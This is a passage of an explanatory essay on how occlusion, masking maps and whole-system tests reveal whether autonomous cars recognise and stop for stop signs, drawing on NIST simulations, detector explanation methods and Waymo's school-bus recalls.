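Most of the tests took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, where a car approached a stop sign along a straight road at 30 mph. The first set of scenarios varied cloud, rain, fog, the sun's height and its compass direction, with three levels of each. Combining these with four levels of occlusion (none, low, moderate and high) gave 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. A second set added 1,056 scenarios with harsher weather and more obstacles, including trees, bushes, a pole and a pedestrian. Some signs in this set had graffiti or other alterations.

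In clear weather, with nothing blocking the sign, the mean confidence passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance and kept rising. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign in the same weather, the mean confidence was near zero at 25.55 metres and passed 0.75 only inside 13.55 metres. By the study's formula, a car that first reacted at that point would stop about 12 metres beyond the sign.

Vassilev and colleagues describe eight such failures in detail:

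| Scenario | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulance, clear weather | Near 0 | Inside 13.55 m |
| Ambulance, rain at night | Near 0 | About 12.55 m |
| Ambulance, rain by day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Ambulance, cloud, rain, fog and low light | Near 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree, heavy rain, fog and low sun | 0.70 | 19.55 m briefly, then about 8 m |
| Altered sign, clear weather | 0.40 | About 8 m |
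| Altered sign, low sun | 0.40 | 19.55 m briefly, then about 8 m |
| Altered sign, fog and low sun | Near 0 | 11–12 m |

In the four ambulance scenarios, bad weather delayed recognition by only one to three metres compared with clear weather. When a tree partly hid the sign, mean confidence at the stopping distance was 0.70, even in much worse weather. In these cases, what stood in front of the sign seems to have mattered more than the weather. Across the whole experiment, however, Vassilev and colleagues found that poor light, from fog or a low sun, had the greatest effect on the detectors. Both findings can be true, because rain can make little difference to recognition when an ambulance hides most of the sign until the car is close.

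The rainy results are worse than they look in the table. The simulations use the dry-road stopping distance even for rain, but on wet asphalt, with a friction coefficient of 0.25, the same formula gives 50.7 metres. A confidence of 0.70 at 25.55 metres looks like a near miss on a dry road, but in heavy rain the car should have started to react 25 metres earlier.

Confidence didn't always rise as the car approached. In the night-time rain scenario, it climbed to about 0.68 at 16.55 metres and fell to 0.55 at 13.55 metres before recovering. Measuring at a single distance could have made the results look better or worse than they were.

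The altered sign is the most relevant case to the question of cues because nothing was in front of it. Vassilev and colleagues changed its contrast, texture and colour and tested it in bright, clear weather. Mean confidence was about 0.65 at distances of 43.55 to 34.55 metres, dropped to 0.15 at 31.55 metres, and was about 0.40 at the stopping distance. The detectors were also close to agreement at 31.55 metres, so most of them had lost the sign. This shows that they needed something about the normal look of a stop sign, but it doesn't show which property they needed, because all three changed together.

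In the "high occlusion" scenarios, a fire engine stood behind the sign and acted as camouflage. Despite the scenarios' name, the fire engine did not necessarily hide any of the sign's face, but if it was red, it would have made the octagon's edge harder to find. Covering the surroundings with grey would not reveal this weakness, because the grey would remove the camouflage.

### Two runs with a real car

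Tests on a real vehicle with a camera and a human driver followed the simulations. In two reported runs, a person stood in front of the stop sign and partly hid it. The detectors processed the camera images but didn't control the car.

In the run at 10 mph, the driver slowed to about 5 mph during the approach. The mean confidence rose above 0.75 at about 28 metres and stayed high until about 12 metres. At around 10 metres it suddenly fell from 0.85 to 0.15, and it rose above 0.75 again at about 7 metres, just before the 6-metre stopping distance for 10 mph. Vassilev and colleagues count this drop as unsafe because it could make a vehicle stop braking.

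At 25 mph, the mean confidence stayed near zero from 39 metres down to the stopping distance of 19 metres. All five detectors missed the stop sign over that range, so comparing their outputs would have given no warning. Confidence did not pass 0.75 until about 13 metres.

The two runs may have gone so differently because of the higher speed, which can blur a camera image. A small difference in position could also explain it, because a person standing some way in front of a sign hides a different part of it as the camera moves. Two runs are enough to confirm that late and unstable recognition happens outside the simulator, but too few to tell how often it happens or how much of it is due to speed.

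The simulations also have limits. CARLA's images aren't photorealistic, its weather is simplified and its cameras don't produce motion blur. The detectors had learned from photographs, so they may have struggled partly because the simulated images looked unfamiliar. That can't be the whole explanation, because they easily recognised the unobstructed sign in the same simulator. They were also general-purpose detectors, not a carmaker's own system. Vassilev and colleagues picked the eight cases to illustrate failures, and report that a significant portion of the scenarios met their standard, so the cases don't show how likely such failures are.

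### How much is hidden, and which part

The NIST study grades occlusion by the object and its position, not by how much of the sign is hidden. *Beyond Accuracy* (Noe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) controlled the amount directly, using 30 British road signs and leaving 100%, 80%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 20% or 10% of each image visible. The covering was either an opaque rectangle in a random place, to imitate a vehicle, tree or pedestrian, or a rectangle growing upwards from the bottom edge, to imitate a vehicle directly ahead.

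Four systems then had to explain what each sign meant. All used GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, so the results don't measure the best models of 2026. One system answered directly, one reasoned step by step, one followed three fixed stages, and one divided the work between three copies of the model with different roles. The systems made three attempts at each picture, producing 4,680 answers in total. GPT-4o also scored each answer from 0 to 10 against a reference written by people.

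Dividing the number of answers with more than 7 points by the total at each level gives these shares:

| Image visible | Answers scoring above 7 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 70% | 39% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 30% | 8% |
| 20% | 9% |
| 10% | 5% |

Good answers became much rarer as visibility fell from 50% to 30%. The table probably overstates how well the systems did at low visibility. A stricter automatic check, which tested whether answers meant the same as the reference, rejected 22% of high-scoring answers at full visibility and more than half when at most 30% of the image was visible. But this check was sometimes too strict, and in a sample of 49 answers it rejected 17 that a human marker accepted.

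The scores depended on the type of covering as well as the amount. When the rectangle grew from the bottom, the scores fell gradually because the upper part of the sign, which Noe and colleagues say contains the distinguishing text and symbols, stayed visible for longer. On a "no stopping" sign, the hours "8–20" remained visible until only about 30% of the image was left. With the random rectangle, the scores fell more steeply between full and half visibility because even a moderate block could cover the decisive part.

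This agrees with the idea behind an occlusion map, that some places matter more than others, but the pattern won't be the same for every sign. Noe and colleagues don't report a separate result for the stop sign. The word STOP is in the middle of the sign, so a covering that rises from the bottom reaches the letters after a third of the sign's height and hides them completely after two thirds. A model that depends on reading STOP might fail earlier than one reading the hours at the top of a "no stopping" sign, but if it can also use the octagon and the red, it might still recognize the sign when more of it is covered.

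### Training on hidden signs

A classifier trained only on fully visible signs isn't trained to recognize half-hidden ones. For *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025), Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues collected 5,746 photographs of 26 types of sign, some fully visible and others partly hidden by branches, billboards or other objects. They used only the 12 types with enough pictures, and the stop sign was not among them.

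YOLO11x, a network trained on 11,000 pictures of visible signs, was 95% accurate on visible signs but only 64% accurate on partly hidden ones. It did particularly badly when more than 50–60% of the sign was covered. Two other networks trained on visible signs, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet, were 56% and 52% accurate on partly hidden signs. These two figures are harder to interpret without matching results for visible signs, because the networks may have been poorly trained. In a separate test on the collection, versions with only the last layer retrained scored about 51% and 52%.

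Photographing hidden signs takes a lot of work, so Gimaletdinova and colleagues pasted squares, stripes and other shapes onto pictures of visible signs and trained YOLO11x and a network of their own on the results. On real hidden signs, accuracy ranged from 55% to 82%. The highest figure is well above the 64% that YOLO11x reached without pasted shapes, so the shapes may have helped, but training that included real hidden signs worked better. With it, the team's own network reached 96% and another network, VGG16, reached 99%. The paper doesn't say whether the same physical sign could appear in both the training and test photographs, which would make these two figures too high.

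The experiment is relevant to masking because the pasted shapes are much like masks. Jain and colleagues' network became far more tolerant of black squares after it was retrained on images containing them. Gimaletdinova's results suggest that tolerance of simple shapes doesn't fully carry over to branches and billboards. A stop-sign classifier that passes a test with grey squares may therefore still fail when a tree hides part of the sign, so a developer needs to test it on photographs of real obstructions.

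### How Tesla looked for hidden signs

Partly hidden stop signs are rare in ordinary recordings, so a company has to search for them. In a February 2020 talk, Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described how his team did this. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, one clue was that the boxes drawn around signs behind foliage flickered on and off. Electrek reported that the search began with only a few images. The team trained a detector for such signs on pictures it already had, then sent it to customers' cars to collect similar images. The cars sent back tens of thousands of new examples, which the team used to improve the main system.

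With this method, a detector trained on a few partly hidden signs will mostly find others like them, and signs so overgrown that it misses them won't be sent back. Repeating the search with a better detector each time finds more of the missed signs but may not find them all.

Tesla also changed how it measured progress. *How Tesla uses neural network at scale in production* (2020), a summary of the same talk, describes a stop-sign test set divided by condition, with separate results for heavily hidden signs, tilted signs and signs in heavy rain or snow. Because so few signs are hidden, overall accuracy can stay high while accuracy on them falls. Neither account of the talk gives an accuracy for hidden stop signs before or after the new data, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

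Foliage was one of many difficulties. Construction workers wave stop signs, school buses carry them, and some hang next to other signs that change what the driver has to do. Roboflow (2020), reporting on another of Karpathy's talks from that year, adds signs in unusual mountings, signs that apply only under certain conditions and signs that don't require the car to stop. For the last two, the car has to work out what the sign means in its setting, so getting better at recognizing half-hidden signs doesn't help.

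### Which missed signs count

In *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent system that combines a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. They report that it missed 0.49% of signs in more than 2,500 hours of driving across over 60 countries.

It is unclear whether that figure includes badly hidden signs. The system grades each sign's occlusion on five levels from 0% to 100%. Lazar and colleagues say they filter out signs whose defining features are compromised, so that the benchmark measures the detector rather than the visibility. But in their results section, they report evaluating all objects up to 200 metres away without filtering.

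It is reasonable to leave out signs that nobody could recognise when comparing two detectors, but an estimate of how often a car will drive past a stop sign without stopping should include them, because the danger is the same whether the detector failed or a hedge hid the sign. A developer should report the miss rate at each level of occlusion, as Tesla did for its separate conditions, along with the number of signs at each level.

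### Markings that hide almost nothing

A classifier can also misread a sign that is almost entirely visible. IEEE Spectrum's *Slight Street Sign Modifications Can Completely Fool Machine Learning Algorithms* (2017) reported early work by Eykholt and others in which small markings on a stop sign led a classifier to label it a speed-limit sign in every test image. People could still see that it was a stop sign. The classifier was trained on only about 4,500 signs, and those in autonomous cars would probably be more robust, according to IEEE Spectrum, though not necessarily immune.

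An occlusion map can be completely flat for a sign that is vulnerable in this way. The map shows the effect of covering part of the image, but a marking can add evidence for another label. As in the earlier three-label example, that can lower the stop-sign probability even if the evidence for a stop sign is unchanged. A map with 169 patch positions tests the same grey square in 169 places on a photograph, but it doesn't test the marking.

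A map that shows only small drops, like classifier B's, is even less reassuring when the classifier's cues are redundant. The small drops suggest that B can cope with a branch that hides only the letters or only the rim, but they don't show how far its score could fall if something new, such as a sticker or graffiti, appeared on the sign. To find that out, a developer has to test the classifier on signs that have stickers and graffiti.

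## From the classifier's cues to the vehicle's behaviour

Suppose a developer has run all these tests on a stop-sign classifier, including the ones with stickers and graffiti, and finds that its score depends on the red, the outline and the word, not on the sky or the junction. It is tempting to conclude that a car with this classifier will stop at stop signs. That conclusion needs four premises:

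1. The masking results are faithful, so the classifier really does depend on those cues.
2. The test images resemble what the car's cameras record on the road.
3. A classifier that depends on the right cues recognises the sign early enough for the car to stop.
4. A car that has recognised the sign stops, and stays stopped for as long as it should.

Any of these premises can be false while the other three are true. Even then, the car may still stop. If its classifier misses a sign, for example, the car can stop because the car in front has stopped or because a stored map records the sign.

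### Faithful maps when the output is a list of boxes

Doubts about fill values and redundancy apply to a vehicle as much as to any classifier. The effect of a mask is also harder to measure in a vehicle, which usually runs a detector that returns many boxes, each with a position and a set of label probabilities. Masking part of a stop sign may shift only the box, change only the label, or lose both, so a single score can't capture the effect.

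Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, extended the random masks of RISE to detectors. Their method, D-RISE, measures how closely the detector's output on a masked image resembles the original detection. If t is the original detection and j is a box proposed on the masked image, their similarity is

s(t, j) = IoU(t, j) × cos(t, j) × O(j).

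IoU, or intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The second factor is the cosine similarity of their label probabilities, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists, divided by the length of each list. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. O(j) is the objectness, the probability that the box contains an object of any kind. D-RISE leaves it out for detectors that don't compute it. Because the factors are multiplied, one low value makes the similarity low.

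For example, suppose the original box is 60 by 60 pixels, and the closest box on the masked image is the same size but 20 pixels further right. The boxes share 2,400 pixels and together cover 4,800, so the IoU is 0.5. If the new box has probabilities of 0.6 for "stop sign", 0.3 for "traffic light" and 0.1 for "parking meter", its cosine similarity with a pure stop-sign label is 0.88. With an objectness of 0.9, the overall similarity is 0.5 × 0.88 × 0.9 = 0.40.

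D-RISE compares the original detection with every box the detector draws on the masked image and keeps the highest similarity. It then weights each mask by that similarity, whereas RISE uses the classifier's score. A second stop sign elsewhere in the photograph doesn't interfere, because its box doesn't overlap the first sign's box. With 5,000 masks, the method took about 70 seconds per image for the detector YOLOv3 and 170 for Faster R-CNN. The same runs produced explanations for every detection in the image.

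The cosine factor in D-RISE can stay high even when the classifier becomes much less confident. When the sign's letters were covered, classifier A gave "stop sign" a probability of 0.31. If the other 42 labels share the remaining 0.69 evenly, the cosine similarity with a pure stop-sign label is still 0.95. If "no entry" has a probability of 0.60, the similarity is 0.46. The D-RISE score therefore falls sharply when one other label gains most of the lost probability, but hardly changes when many labels share it, unless the objectness or the box changes too. If the vehicle acts on a probability threshold, the developer should record the probability as well.

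D-RISE can also make a map for a sign that the detector missed, which ordinary occlusion mapping does poorly. The researcher draws a box around the missed sign and uses it as t. In one photograph, YOLOv3 missed a backpack, but the map still highlighted the straps. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that in such cases the detector responds to the right features but loses the object at a later step, such as discarding overlapping boxes. If the map highlights nothing relevant, the detector has probably not learned the features.

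The best way to address doubts about faithfulness is to plant a known cue, as Petsiuk and colleagues did with stop signs. They drew a round marker at an upper corner of the box around every stop sign and fire hydrant in COCO's training images, then trained YOLOv3 on those images. On test images without markers, its average precision, a measure of how well a detector finds and places objects, was a relative 12.69% lower for stop signs than before. The detector had learned to use the marker but could usually find stop signs without it. When they put a hydrant's marker on empty background, the detector reported a hydrant there, and the D-RISE map highlighted the marker. Moving the marker inside the box made the predicted box narrower, so the marker also affected where the detector placed the object.

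These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the map found the marker. A marker, like the pictures that Casper and colleagues planted, is also easier to find than most natural cues. Still, a developer who plants a cue, finds it on the map and runs control patches can reasonably accept the first premise for large, separate cues.

### Test images and the road

A faithful map describes the cues the classifier uses only for the photographs from which the map was made. Clear, close photographs can't show whether the classifier uses the sign's red face or the junction when the letters are too far away to read.

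A developer can answer this objection by drawing the test images at random from the car's own recordings, at every distance from which the car needs to recognise signs. If the masking results point to the right cues in all 300 of 300 randomly chosen approaches, the developer can be 95% confident that they would do so in at least 99% of such approaches. (If the true rate were 99%, 300 successes in a row would happen only about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.) Showing a rate of at least 99.9% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 approaches, again without a failure.

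This works only for conditions that appear reasonably often in the recordings. A random sample of 300 approaches might include no signs behind hedges, so those need a separate sample.

### Recognition in time

A detector can respond to the right cues and still recognise a stop sign too late. In the NIST simulation with a parked ambulance in clear weather, the detectors' mean confidence passed the threshold about 12 metres after the car should have begun to react. The ambulance had hidden the sign until then, so using better cues would not have helped much.

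A car has many images of each sign, and it may also have a stored map and other sensors. All three can make up for a missed sign, so they affect what we can infer about the car from a masking result.

Memory across frames helps a great deal when the classifier recognises the sign in some images and misses it in others, but very little when something keeps blocking the sign. At 30 mph, a camera taking ten images per second records one every 1.3 metres, or about 25 between 60 metres from the sign and the stopping distance of 26 metres. If the classifier had a 30% chance of recognising the sign in each image, and the chances were independent, it would miss the sign in all 25 only about once in 7,500 approaches. But the chances aren't independent, because a parked van can hide the sign in one image after another. In NIST's test with a real car at 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign for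 20 metres.

The car's memory can also hide the effect of a mask. If a researcher covers the sign in one frame, the car may still stop because it recognised the sign in the previous one. To find out whether the car needs the sign, the researcher has to cover it in every frame. The researcher can also cover it only from a certain distance onwards, to find out how early the car must have seen the sign for memory to be enough.

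A car whose map records a stop sign may stop there even if its camera never detects one. If the car still stops when a researcher masks the sign, the map may be the reason, so the stop doesn't by itself show that the classifier can recognise a hidden sign. At new roadworks, where the sign isn't on the map, the car has to detect it. Updating a map can also change a car's behaviour without changing its vision. In 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, recalled software that could let its cars drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on its operations and update the vehicles' maps.

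If the car also uses lidar, masking the sign in the camera image doesn't remove it from the lidar data. Lidar can still detect a flat plate on a pole and measure its distance, though not its colour. The car then receives a combination of sensor data that would hardly ever occur on a road, and its response may reflect the conflict between the sensors rather than the loss of the sign. A fair test would remove the sign from both, which is much harder than masking part of a photograph.

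The car's own recorded motion can also reveal that it is going to stop. If it was already braking when the camera took the image, a model that also receives its recent positions may predict a stop with no sign in view. Images taken before the braking began are therefore better to use.

### Removing objects from a driving model's view

Some newer systems, like the network that Gagvani and colleagues tested, have no separate stop-sign score. Researchers can still mask the input, but they usually remove a whole object and measure how much the planned path changes.

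*Auto-JEPA* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) reports a large test of this kind. Its model receives four frames from a front camera, the car's last four positions and a route command such as "turn left". It converts these inputs into 8,192 numbers, which the paper calls the driving intent. The model uses the intent to find the 300 most similar paths in a memory of 110,335 recorded ones, removes those likely to leave the drivable area and picks the path with the highest predicted quality. Each path covers the next four seconds.

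For 15,364 scenes, Yang and colleagues masked all the road users in all four frames, then repeated the test with random masks of the same total area. They measured the change as

1 − cos(z, z′),

where z is the intent for the original frames and z′ the intent for the masked ones. The average change was 0.080 for the road users and 0.027 for the random masks. Masking the road users had the larger effect in 71.1% of scenes.

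This is good evidence that the model responds more to road users than to an average part of the picture. The random masks rule out the possibility that covering any area of that size would have the same effect. The objection that masked images are unlike the training data is also weaker than usual, because the model's training included frames with random areas erased and sequences with whole frames missing.

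The size of the effect is harder to interpret. The ratio of the two averages is 2.97, but it depends on the scale, as it did with probabilities and log-odds. A change of 0.080 corresponds to an angle of about 23 degrees between the two lists of numbers, and 0.027 to about 13 degrees, a ratio of only 1.7. Neither scale measures the change in the vehicle's path in metres, and the model might choose the same path after a small change of intent. The random masks are also a fairly weak control, because they often cover sky or buildings, while vehicles tend to be on the road ahead. Random masks placed only on or near the road would be a stricter comparison.

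Yang and colleagues also covered single vehicles and compared the paths chosen with and without the cover. Covering a vehicle directly ahead changed the path considerably, while covering one in the next lane that didn't affect the car changed it very little. These are examples, and the effect was not counted over the whole collection. In one stop-and-go scene, covering even an influential vehicle had a small effect because the original plan moved the car only 0.17 metres.

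The road users in this test were moving objects such as cars, not signs. An older paper, *ChauffeurNet* (2018), tested a driving network in 20 simulated scenarios with and without stop signs, and in another 20 with and without other vehicles. The network behaved correctly in all of them, which the paper takes as confirmation that it had learned to respond to the right features.

For stop signs, that conclusion is sound in the sense that the sign must have caused the stop, because nothing else changed. But the network received a simplified overhead drawing of the scene, made from the output of a separate perception system, instead of a camera image. The test therefore supports the premise that recognition leads to stopping, but it doesn't show whether a camera classifier uses the letters or the rim. The 20 successes also don't rule out a fairly high failure rate, since a network that failed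 in 14% of such scenarios would still pass 20 in a row about one time in twenty.

A test for camera-based models could combine the two designs. The researcher would choose scenes where the car approaches a stop sign at a steady speed with no vehicle ahead, mask the sign in every frame, and measure in metres how far the end of the planned path moves. The control would be a mask of the same size on another roadside object. If masking the sign moved the end of the path much further than the control did, the researcher could then mask only the letters or only the rim. Inserting a stop sign into an empty scene, as Gagvani and colleagues did, would test the same dependence in reverse.

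### School buses: recognition without staying stopped

The strongest case against the last premise comes from real roads. American school buses have a stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from the side while children get on or off. Every state requires drivers to stop for a bus with its arm out and its red lights flashing. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around such a bus.

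Waymo recalled the software on 3,067 vehicles that December. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus could set off again too early. Its software has features that keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features predated a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that release, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way and should move on.

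If the recall report is right, the cars had recognised enough to stop, and an error later in the system made them leave. Even a perfect occlusion map of the stop arm would not have revealed that error. The report is the manufacturer's own account, but it is detailed and attributes the fault to a particular software release.

The recall doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive on after recognising ordinary stop signs, because this fault depended on something peculiar to school buses. An ordinary stop sign isn't a vehicle, so a car can't be in its way. But a second recall shows a similar gap without any priority vehicle. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on faster roads a Waymo car might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. A developer therefore has to test the whole system to find out whether recognition leads to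 stopping.

Waymo installed the school-bus fix between 5 and 17 November 2025. It linked 12 citations to the fault, all issued between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. Austin's school district had counted 20 citations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), so at least eight were not among Waymo's 12. More incidents followed in 2026, including one on 25 March described in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

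On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy works. The agency said most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo completed the fix. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and quotes Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026".

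Neither statement shows whether the fix worked. The later incidents may have had a different cause, and publicity may have made people report more of them. Waymo's reply is some evidence of improvement, but a citation is issued only if somebody records the passing and an authority acts on it. Schools are also closed for much of the summer. A better measure would be the number of illegal passings per thousand encounters with stopped buses. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters for each vehicle in its December 2025 letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*.

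### The January case in Austin

One of the later incidents unfolded differently from the one in the recall. The National Transportation Safety Board describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, in clear weather and daylight, a school bus in Austin stopped with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other vehicles then passed the bus.

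The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No" after a fourth vehicle had passed the bus. The car then drove past while the bus's arms were still out. Another vehicle followed it, and no one crashed.

The car had correctly stopped, but it left after a worker gave the wrong answer to its question. This is another counterexample to the premise that a car stays stopped once it has recognised a reason to stop, though it is unclear how much the software had recognised. The software may have sent the question because it had low confidence about the bus or the signals, or because a rule required confirmation even when it had high confidence about both. The worker's "No" is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active.

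### What logged images could add

Reports like these describe what a car did, and several faults can produce the same behaviour. They can't identify a visual cue, and neither could the braking in the Burger King video, because nobody varied one cue while keeping the others the same. The bus showed a red octagon, the word STOP, flashing lights and a large yellow body at once. The other traffic may also have mattered, since a driving model could treat cars moving past a bus as evidence that passing is allowed.

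The car's logs could narrow this down. In its letter, NHTSA asked Waymo for video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after it, alongside the software's planned paths and its predictions for other road users. It also asked for recordings of any remote assistance, for more views of perception and planning where the video doesn't explain the behaviour, and for Waymo's method of detecting and classifying stopped school buses. With such records, an investigator could first work out which stage failed and then choose a test:

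| Possible fault | What the log would show | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| The detector missed the stop arm | No label for the arm | D-RISE with a box drawn around the arm |
| The detector found the bus but misjudged its signals | A bus labelled as inactive | Edit the arm and the lights separately |
| The planner set off despite correct labels | Correct labels and a path past the bus | Replay the planner with the bus removed from its predictions |
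| The remote answer overrode correct labels | Correct labels until the answer arrived | Replay with the answer changed to "Yes" |

Masking the camera images is useful only for the first two faults. For these, the investigator could make eight versions of each recording, with the arm out or folded, the lights on or off, and the passing traffic present or removed. If folding the arm changes nothing while the lights are on, but switching off the lights makes the software treat the bus as inactive, the lights are the cue it needs. The investigator has to edit every frame and, for the arm and the traffic, the lidar data too.

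A single frame may catch flashing lights while they are dark. In a map made from that frame, the lights would appear not to matter, even if the software relies on the flashing. The investigator should therefore mask the lights over several complete flashes.

The investigator should also run the same tests on recordings in which a Waymo car stayed stopped for a bus. If the software depended on the lights in those cases too, that alone can't explain why some cars drove on. The investigator would then have to look for differences in the lights, the view of them or the later stages of the software.
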